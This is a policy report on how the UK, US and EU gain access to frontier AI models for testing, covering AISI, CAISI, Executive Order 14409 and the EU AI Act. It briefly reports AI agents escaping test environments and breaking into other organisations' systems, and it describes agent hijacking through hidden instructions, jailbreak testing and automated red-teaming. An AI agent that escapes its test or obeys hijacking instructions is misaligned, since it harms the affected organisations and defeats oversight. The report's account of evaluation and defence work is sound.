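OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, and Anthropic declined to comment on Politico's story. When it announced Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had said that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access at home and abroad as soon as possible. OpenAI had been more openly critical in June, when the White House asked it to limit the release of another model. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next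 model release* (2026). The company also complained that such limits kept the best tools from "global partners", according to Hiru News. Neither remark was about AISI, but both suggest that OpenAI would rather have shared its models more widely. Politico described a choice between letting AISI down and angering the White House, and Anthropic had seen in June that angering the US government could hurt its business.

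Britain answered that the risks "do not stop at national borders". An American model can attack a British hospital if someone steals or misuses it, or if an agent escapes from a test, as the Australian case showed. Early access had also been useful. About a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the UK government drew on AISI's tests in an open letter warning business leaders about the model's hacking abilities.

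The British argument strongly supports sharing information, but it doesn't show that AISI needs access to the model itself. The US government alone could have reviewed Mythos 5.1 and told Britain what it found. British ministers could then have warned hospitals and banks, but they would have had to trust another government's tests, much as governments had to trust the companies' tests in 2023.

### A legal duty to give access

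Labour had planned a law to turn the companies' 2023 promises of pre-release testing into legal obligations. The technology secretary said in November 2024 that he would introduce it within a year, but ministers delayed it. *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025) reports that unnamed Labour sources told the Guardian that ministers did this to please the Trump administration.

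The idea returned in 2026, when Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, responded to the Mythos 5.1 news by calling for mandatory testing. He said an institute that relies on volunteers "has no teeth", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. In August Narayan had defended voluntary testing without ruling out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

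If the law had been in force in September and had covered every model released in Britain, it would not have applied to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to Americans. It would have applied to Opus 5.5 and the new GPT-6 models if the companies released them in Britain. It would also have given the companies a good reason to refuse the White House's request, which would not normally have excused them from obeying the law.

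But the White House could then have replaced its request with an order. In June Anthropic took two models offline everywhere to comply with one, and an American company facing conflicting British and American laws would very probably follow the American one. A British duty would still have been useful, because it would have forced the US government to restrict an ally formally and in public, which is politically harder than a quiet request.

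### Access as a condition of sale

Britain could instead bar a company from selling a model there until AISI had tested it. Unlike a fine, this wouldn't require a court to collect money from a foreign company. But it would have made no difference to Mythos 5.1, because there were no British sales to block.

The companies could have satisfied both governments over Opus 5.5 and the GPT-6 models by postponing the British launch until the American review ended. British customers would then have waited along with AISI. A 17-day delay would have done little harm, but nobody knew in September how long it would last, and British officials already feared economic damage if the country fell behind in access to the best models. The threat would also have been weak, since the companies need Washington's permission to export at all.

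A narrower condition could apply only to government departments and critical services such as power grids. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help set requirements for the British firms that would check AI used there. Requiring an AISI test as well would harm the public less than a general ban on sales, but it would also put less pressure on the companies.

### Contracts and treaties

AISI could replace its voluntary agreements with contracts requiring access a fixed number of days before release. In September, a contract would have made it harder for a company to comply with an informal request. But after June, any developer's lawyers would have asked for an exception for government security concerns. Without that exception, AISI could have sued, but a court would have been very unlikely to rule within 17 days, and damages awarded a year later would not have let AISI test the model in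 time.

An agreement with Washington could have changed the most in September, because it would bind the government that made the request. If it had also covered restricted models, it could even have given AISI access to Mythos 5.1. An agreement would have to let both governments test at the same time, or make the American review finish early enough to leave AISI time. In June President Trump signed an order asking companies to submit advanced models for voluntary government review 30 days before release. If American agencies used all 30 days and AISI had to wait for them to finish, it would get the model on release day.

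Talks apparently restored access in October. Narayan credited "the conversations we've had" but warned that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that he wanted an international agreement on AI, the "Manchester Compact", when Britain hosts the G20 summit in November 2027. The compact would include a principle that independent experts can check how developers manage risks, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries. He cited a letter in which AISI warned that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

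*UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. In September he called worldwide AI regulation a "globalist scheme". A compact without the United States would do little for AISI's access to American models. A bilateral deal on testing looks more achievable, because it would not require Trump to accept global rules.

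### Testing models that are already public

AISI needs no special permission to test a model that anyone can use. It could have tested Opus 5.5's safeguards as an ordinary customer from the day Anthropic released it, but it could not have switched off the cyber filters to measure the model's full abilities, or reported flaws in time for Anthropic to fix them before release. This approach would not have worked at all for Mythos 5.1.

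Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, give testers much more freedom. AISI can remove their safeguards, fine-tune them and examine their internals, and no government can take back a copy that AISI has already downloaded. They are less capable than the leading models, though Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, said in June that they might be only five to seven months behind (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*).

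In its April letter to business leaders, the government cited AISI's estimate that frontier capabilities were doubling every four months. At that rate, capabilities would grow by a factor of 2^(5/4), or about 2.4, over a five-month lag and 2^(7/4), or about 3.4, over a seven-month lag. If the lag stays the same, AISI will be able to download a model as capable as Mythos 5.1 some time between February and April 2027.

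## The US centre for AI testing and its changes of mandate

The US centre tests AI models and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. Like AISI, it depends on voluntary agreements with developers and cannot stop a release. It has far less money than AISI, although most of the leading developers are American. The White House has intervened in its work repeatedly since April 2026.

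### Three names

A 2023 executive order by President Biden created the centre as the US AI Safety Institute, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Under that name, it drafted guidance to help developers measure and reduce their models' risks, and it helped launch the International Network.

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and made it the AI industry's main point of contact in the government. A month later the president's AI Action Plan gave it the job of studying Chinese frontier models and publishing evaluations of them, including how closely they follow the Chinese Communist Party's line. In slides from March, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre, none of which mentions safety: spreading AI through the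 US economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting the secure deployment of American AI, and protecting it from adversaries.

President Trump began calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence" in September 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, and the centre then took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its tasks hardly changed. Several listed on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* are the same as those NIST had listed a year earlier, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre is to make voluntary agreements with developers, assess American and "adversary" systems, and resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.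 Its national security tests are to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. That wording does not rule out work on loss of human control, which AISI studies, but does little to encourage it.

The main change to the centre's mandate came in 2025, but its daily work changed less. Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer, a publication on AI policy, that it kept testing and researching frontier models as it had under Biden.

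### Money and staff

AISI has almost six times the US centre's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The centre has about $15 million this year. Congress provides $10 million, and the other $5 million is half of a two-year loan from a government fund for modernising technology. In November, the Associated Press put the centre's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's, counting only the $10 million from Congress (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Both ratios imply that AISI has between $80 million and $90 million a year.

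The centre has strong technical staff, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning models at OpenAI. But Transformer points out that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that the US centre found. The centre may have found some that went uncredited, since it shares its results with developers in confidence and they need not credit it. However, AISI's results are confidential in much the same way, and the companies did credit AISI.

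### How the centre gets models and tests them

The centre announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. It later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

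The agreements are memoranda of understanding. They give the centre access to models before and after release and let it share results confidentially with the developer, which can use them to improve its safeguards. They also waive the terms of service that would forbid testers to "jailbreak" a model, or get round its safeguards with cleverly written prompts. Developers often supply versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards.

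The centre draws on other agencies for national security tests through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which it chairs. The members come from the Departments of Homeland Security, Energy and War, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. Experts from these agencies can take part in an evaluation, and the taskforce passes findings to the agencies that need them. The centre's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations, but the agreements also allow testing in classified environments. Classified testing matters most for weapons, because the people best able to judge whether a model's answer would help a weapons programme often can't discuss the subject outside a secure room.

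The centre has put particular effort into testing for "agent hijacking", in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document so that an AI agent that reads them abandons its user's task and does the attacker's instead. It built a simulated office suite and had language models fill it with thousands of realistic files. Real attackers adapt, so testing against a fixed list of known attacks usually makes a model look safer than it is. The centre's automated red-teaming program searches for attacks with an evolutionary method that varies the most successful attempts, and it measures how much searching it takes to break each model.

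The announcement of the May agreements was on the Commerce Department's website for less than a week. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* reported on 11 May that the page was gone. The Wall Street Journal later reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that White House officials had told the centre to take it down while they completed an executive order on AI. Removing the page did not itself cancel the agreements, and the executive order that followed still relied on developers handing over models voluntarily.

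### The joint tests of 2024

Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and to share research, access to models and expert staff. According to AISI, the two institutes published a joint pre-deployment evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November 2024 and one of OpenAI's o1 on 18 December.

These models are now far behind the frontier, so the tests are mainly of interest as a precedent. In two consecutive months, two competing American developers let a foreign government's testers work alongside US government testers before release. The arrangement that the White House reportedly interrupted in September 2026 had therefore worked before.

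### What the centre found in Chinese models

On 30 September 2025, NIST published *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which reported the centre's first large public evaluation under its second name. The evaluation compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark and solved over 20 per cent more of the software engineering and cyber tasks.

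The differences in security were larger. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on it were on average 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to follow a hijacker's instructions. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The centre did not test for other governments' narratives, so this result does not show whether American models repeat misleading claims by the US government.

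In July 2026 the centre published a 21-page assessment of GLM-5.2, a model made by the Chinese company Z.ai, which was more favourable than the DeepSeek report. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its cyber ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it.

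| Benchmark (score in per cent) | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: turning known software flaws into attacks | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| CTF-Archive: capture-the-flag tasks | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 92.9 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
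| SMT 2025: advanced school mathematics | 97.8 | 95.0 | 95.7 | 98.7 |

GLM-5.2 matches the American models on science and mathematics, but every model scores above 90 per cent there, so the benchmarks can no longer distinguish between them. It falls far behind on the cyber and software tasks. The PortBench result is especially useful because the centre created that benchmark and has not published it, so no developer could have trained a model on the questions.

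The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The US centre and AISI jointly tested its cyber abilities and published the results a week later, shortly before Moonshot planned to release the weights. In the ExploitBench test, a model receives 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser and has to build the most powerful attack it can from each. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 24 per cent. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

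The testers also ran Kimi K3 ten times on "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated company network. The model reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It finished the whole attack once, which gives a Wilson interval of about 2 to 40 per cent for its success rate. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

The joint report's conclusion that Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models on cyber tasks looks solid, because a gap of 0 against 20 out of 41 is much too large to be chance. Differences of two or three points between models are less reliable, since they could easily come from how the testers ran them. The joint report gave GLM-5.2 a score of 24 per cent on ExploitBench, while the centre's own assessment, published six days earlier, gave it 21.4. The estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability rests on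 ExploitBench alone, so the testers gave it a wider margin of error.

### Measurement or competition

Lutnick presented the DeepSeek evaluation as a victory, saying "American AI dominates" and calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The evaluation also covered the price of DeepSeek's models and the growth in their downloads, which are trade concerns more than security ones. The South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2025) drew attention to the phrase "adversary AI". A reader in a third country could reasonably suspect that the centre had set out to show that American models were better.

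The methods give little support to that suspicion, at least for the more recent reports. The centre ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with the settings its developer recommends, and checked the setup by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores. It also used a prompt from Z.ai that raised the model's mathematics results by 5 to 10 per cent. For capability tests, it turned off the outer safeguards of the American models, which is also routine practice at AISI, although it sounds like favouritism. AISI, which has no mandate to promote American products, measured a similar lag. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

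Chinese open-weight models are also worth testing for safety reasons. Anyone can download them, including hospitals and criminals. Z.ai had published no results of its own on GLM-5.2's cyber abilities, safeguards or resistance to hijacking. Outside testing matters more for open-weight models than for most others, because a developer cannot withdraw a model that thousands of people have already copied.

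Both purposes therefore shape the centre's work, and competition affects what it publishes more than what it measures. The Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of Chinese models, while its agreements with American developers provide for sharing results in confidence. The published comparisons include American models, but as the standard that Chinese models fail to reach. If the centre found a serious flaw in an American model and the developer fixed it quietly, the public might never hear of it, whereas a Chinese developer would learn of a similar flaw from a government press release.

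### Directors and the June block

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director. The White House forced him out after four days. Officials had realised that he used to work for Anthropic, according to the Washington Post's account as reported by MeriTalk. The administration was then in a dispute with the company, which had sued after the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk and so barred defence contractors from using its technology. Chris Fall, an Energy Department official from Trump's first term, took over later in April and resigned in July. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has been acting director since, and the centre still had no permanent head in November.

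It is reasonable to object to a company's former employee running tests on its models, but the usual remedy is to make the official sell any shares and stay out of decisions about the company, as Ian Hogarth partly did at AISI. Dismissing Burns over a previous job also greatly narrows the choice of directors, because much of the expertise is in a handful of companies.

The centre appears to have had little influence on the June decision to block Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The government restricted both models to citizens, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone. The order came from the Commerce Department, the centre's parent, but Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle among people the president listens to, including David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser; Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent;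 and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The centre seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall received a briefing on what it could do. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday, while Bessent and Wiles pressed Commerce to restore access.

Political officials should probably decide whether to block a product worldwide, because doing so affects trade and alliances as well as security. The problem in June was that officials restricted two models without publishing test results that would let outsiders judge whether the danger justified the restrictions.

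### The stop to publication

The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that in early June officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing model assessments while agencies carried out the new executive order (reprinted in the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*). The centre kept testing models internally. However, NIST (2026) released the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July. The joint report on Kimi K3 followed on 23 July, and NIST updated it on 12 August.

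The simplest explanation is that officials made an exception for Chinese models. The Action Plan calls for such reports, and neither report revealed anything about an unreleased American system. The Kimi K3 report would also have been hard to hold back, because AISI was a co-author and published it the same day. Alternatively, officials may have relaxed the ban in July and tightened it again later. That would fit the Associated Press report in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that Congress had begun asking why in August. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre, so the public record does not show which explanation is right.

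In the same Associated Press report, two former officials said that the centre's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the administration could soften or suppress findings that the technology industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

The centre was never independent of the president, who appoints the commerce secretary. But NIST has a long reputation for technical neutrality, and a formal chain of command leaves records that Congress can request. With an informal chain of command, it is harder to find out who changed a report. The supporters' argument has some merit, since the centre had very little influence in June, but influence gained this way would depend on the centre's findings being welcome.

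### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Mythos Preview showed how well a model could find and exploit software flaws. The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release. In early August, an official told CBS News that the framework was final (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026).

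A participating developer first submits its model for evaluation. Agencies test the model's cyber abilities with a classified set of benchmarks, and the director of the NSA decides whether the model crosses a secret threshold that makes it a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it, and the government helps the developer choose those partners. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, the order states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing or pre-clearance.

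An earlier draft had a 90-day window. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) reported that Sacks called the cut to 30 days a "game changer", because developers could fit the review into their other preparations without delaying a launch. He also said the framework should apply only to models with a marked jump in cyber ability, not to every new version.

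The order gives the US centre a small formal role. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency design the framework and consult the commerce secretary through NIST, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026). Some officials complained to the Wall Street Journal that this gave a new group work the centre was already doing. Transformer reported in July that the centre would still play a "crucial" part, which is plausible because it had the agreements and the experience of more than 40 evaluations.

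Giving the work to the NSA has advantages, because the agency knows more about cyberattacks than any civilian body and secret test questions cannot leak into a model's training data. But the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. It proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments, while federal agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from developers. An extra check would use up part of a 30-day window, but it would catch errors that the NSA has little reason to look for.

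The order also sets no criteria for choosing trusted partners. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that this could let an administration punish companies it is in conflict with. The federation wants NIST to publish criteria, which would at least let a rejected company see which requirement it failed to meet. For now, outsiders know little about how the framework works. After a lawsuit, the administration agreed in September to release documents to the non-profit Protect Democracy Project but then declined to produce key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

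### Proposals for a basis in statute

The centre's current duties are not written into law, so an administration can change or drop them without asking Congress. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee considered in late June, would write them into law and raise the centre's funding to $20 million. Committee rules prevented members from setting a higher amount. The bill would also require a study of whether the centre should leave NIST or gain further powers.

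The Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, goes much further. It would authorise $100 million and move the centre out of NIST while keeping it in the Commerce Department. The centre would license and oversee private organisations that audit models. Frontier developers would have to engage a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. The draft also contained a clause overriding state laws. Most Democrats found the clause too broad, and their opposition left the draft with almost no chance of passing in the current Congress.

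Supporters of a statute argue mainly that it would protect the centre from sudden political changes and help it recruit, since good researchers hesitate to join an office that may not exist in a year. OpenAI also wants a stronger centre with more resources. The company is not a neutral judge, because it may prefer civilian testers it knows to security agencies that could delay a launch. But it has seen the centre's testing up close, and Transformer's reporting supports its view that the staff are capable.

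Sacks and other advisers warn that overzealous testing could slow releases, whoever does it. This objection is weak against the AI Security and Innovation Act, which mostly lets the centre continue its present work on a slightly larger budget, but stronger against compulsory audits. Some lawmakers worry instead that the Commerce Department's job of promoting economic growth can conflict with finding fault in a leading export. They have discussed moving the centre to the Department of Energy, War or State. The Department of Energy has national security expertise and supercomputers. The Department of War would be a poor choice for a body that needs to publish its work and cooperate with foreign institutes.

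Writing the centre's current duties into law would also make its competitive mission more permanent, including securing American "dominance" in international standards. Legal status alone would not have prevented most of what happened in 2026. The White House could still have removed Burns, ignored the tests in June and told the centre to stop publishing. To prevent an order to stop publishing, Congress would have to require the centre to release its findings on both American and foreign models by a fixed deadline, withholding only details that would help an attacker.

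## The EU AI Office and the power to compel access

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and, unlike the other members of the International Network, it enforces a law. Under the EU AI Act, a developer must give the Office documents and access to a model on request, and the Commission can fine a company that refuses. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. By early December it had sent dozens of requests for information and had not fined anyone.

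### From a provider's duties to a fine

The Act places its strictest duties on developers, or "providers", whose models pose systemic risk. These are risks from the most powerful models that have a significant impact on the EU market, because the models reach many people or could cause large-scale harm to health, security, rights or society. *Article 55* requires these providers to evaluate their models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming), to assess and reduce systemic risks, and to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) also lists a duty to ensure adequate cybersecurity.

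Under *Article 90*, a scientific panel of independent experts may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. At least a simple majority of the panel has to agree, according to SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). The Commission may then use its powers but doesn't have to, and it can also act without an alert.

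The Commission will usually start by requesting information. Article 91 lets it ask for the documents a provider has to keep, plus any other information it needs to judge whether the provider is complying. Each request must give a purpose and a deadline, and warn of the fines for wrong or incomplete answers. The provider must supply what the Commission asks for.

*Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. The evaluation can be used to judge compliance when the provider's information is not enough, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry it out, and can request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, "including source code".

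Source code alone would reveal little about a model's abilities, which depend on its weights. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) therefore specifies that access may include the weights, the servers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a test. The Commission can ask for everything the provider's employees can access. It can also make the provider switch off logging so that the provider can't see what the testers are trying. As written, this is the white-box access that Charnock and colleagues reserve for the most serious cases.

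If the Commission finds a problem, Article 93 lets it ask the provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the representative that a foreign company must appoint in the EU. If an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the provider to reduce that risk. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

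The provision that lets the Commission order compliance does not mention Article 55. If a provider's red-teaming is poor, the Commission apparently can't order it to do better. Instead, it has to either do its own evaluation of the model and find a serious risk, negotiate binding commitments, restrict the model, or impose a fine. So the Commission's power over the most dangerous models depends heavily on its ability to test them.

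The Commission can act faster in an emergency. The implementing regulation lets it order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the law.

*Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. If T is turnover in euros, the ceiling is

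max(0.03 × T, 15 million)

Three per cent of turnover equals €15 million when turnover is €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. For a company with a turnover of €200 million, 3 per cent would be €6 million, so the €15 million ceiling applies, which is 7.5 per cent of its turnover. The rule could therefore be harsher on small developers, although the Commission must keep each fine proportionate. The Commission must also show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and give the company at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

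The maximum fine for refusing access is the same as for breaking the Act's other rules. A company that expected an evaluation to expose a serious breach might therefore prefer to be fined for refusing. The threat of losing the European market is probably a better deterrent. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security, in *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), that an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a fine.

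### What the Code of Practice asks of external evaluators

Providers can show that they comply with the Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The code is voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says companies may show compliance in other ways. According to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

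The safety and security chapter commits signatories to having qualified, independent external evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. A signatory may go without external evaluators only if its model is at least as safe, with regard to the risk in question, as a suitable model that has already been assessed, or if the signatory searched early but could not find qualified evaluators. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

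Both exceptions leave a lot to the provider's judgement. In one, the provider itself argues that its new model is as safe as the old one, a claim that an outside evaluator could usefully check. That exception should seldom cover a new flagship model with much stronger cyber abilities. The other could apply more often, because few organisations have the skills and security to test frontier models.

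Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told reporters in November that the AI Act obliges providers of very capable models to use external experts, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Her claim goes further than Article 55, which requires evaluations but does not specify who must carry them out. The commitment to outside evaluators comes from the code of practice. The Commission could still argue that a company like Meta falls short of the state of the art if it relies only on internal tests. The Commission also takes commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

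### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but that must be too late, because Borak (2026) reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them.

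In one set of requests, the Commission asked developers of advanced models about security, external evaluations and how they monitor models after release. It sent the other set to companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Commission left out some developers of advanced models because it had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

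The requests' title, "Simple request for information", is misleading because companies had to answer them. They concerned general-purpose models, for which Article 91 makes an answer compulsory and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to give one. Mondaq explains that companies don't have to answer a "simple" request when it concerns the AI systems that the Office supervises, such as those built into very large online platforms.

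The Commission then turned to the summer's accidents, in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reported in October that the AI Office had asked both companies for information because it found their voluntary disclosures insufficient. The requests Virkkunen described covered the same subjects as those in August (security, external evaluation and monitoring), so Euronews may have been reporting the earlier requests.

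She was more specific in November. On the 6th, she said, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and which of them had occurred in Europe. The companies had reported incidents, as the law requires, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learnt of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. A legal duty to report can't reveal incidents that a company hasn't noticed. The AI Office also has an anonymous whistleblower channel, which could reveal incidents that staff noticed but managers didn't pass on.

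KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reported that OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies arrived on 24 November. On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers. The Commission has not announced any use of its power to compel access to a model.

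### Staff and bought-in expertise

The AI Office has about 125 staff, according to an October report in The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. An earlier count in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* was 140, including 40 working on AI safety. In July the Commission announced 38 more people to monitor AI companies, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). AISI has more than 100 technical staff but does not have a law to enforce. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, considers the Office's staffing far too low for the risks.

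The Commission can make up part of the difference by hiring outsiders. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and invited bids for technical assistance, including on the safety and security of AI agents. It can also keep a standing list of experts for evaluations or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. In September it was also building its own secure environments for testing models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which cited the German technology site Heise.

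The best outside evaluators have often worked for the companies they would examine, which can create a conflict of interest. Before appointing an expert, the Commission has to consider any contracts the expert has had with the provider being evaluated, or any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify the expert. A stricter rule would make evaluations more independent but leave fewer experts to choose from. The Commission also needs enough good staff to choose contractors well and notice when their tests are weak.

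### Models that are not on the market

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Benifei and three other members of the European Parliament conclude that the rules do not cover the testing phase and so leave Europeans "unprotected". Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, replies that the law applies "starting from the testing phase" if a provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market.

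Article 55 partly supports the Commission's reading, because it requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. However, the duty applies to general-purpose models, and that definition does not yet cover a prototype. The Commission's reading is therefore convincing for a model that was already on sale when it escaped from a test, but much weaker for one that was never released. The Commission's question about which incidents occurred in Europe also matters, because Regnier's argument requires an effect on the internal market.

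A company may also finish a model and use it only internally, for instance to write its own software. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model can count as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. An exception for purely internal processes doesn't cover models with systemic risk. A powerful model used in a company's daily work could therefore fall under the Act even if it has no outside customers. Cases between research and daily use are harder to judge, because a developer can call almost any internal use research.

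### Testing before release

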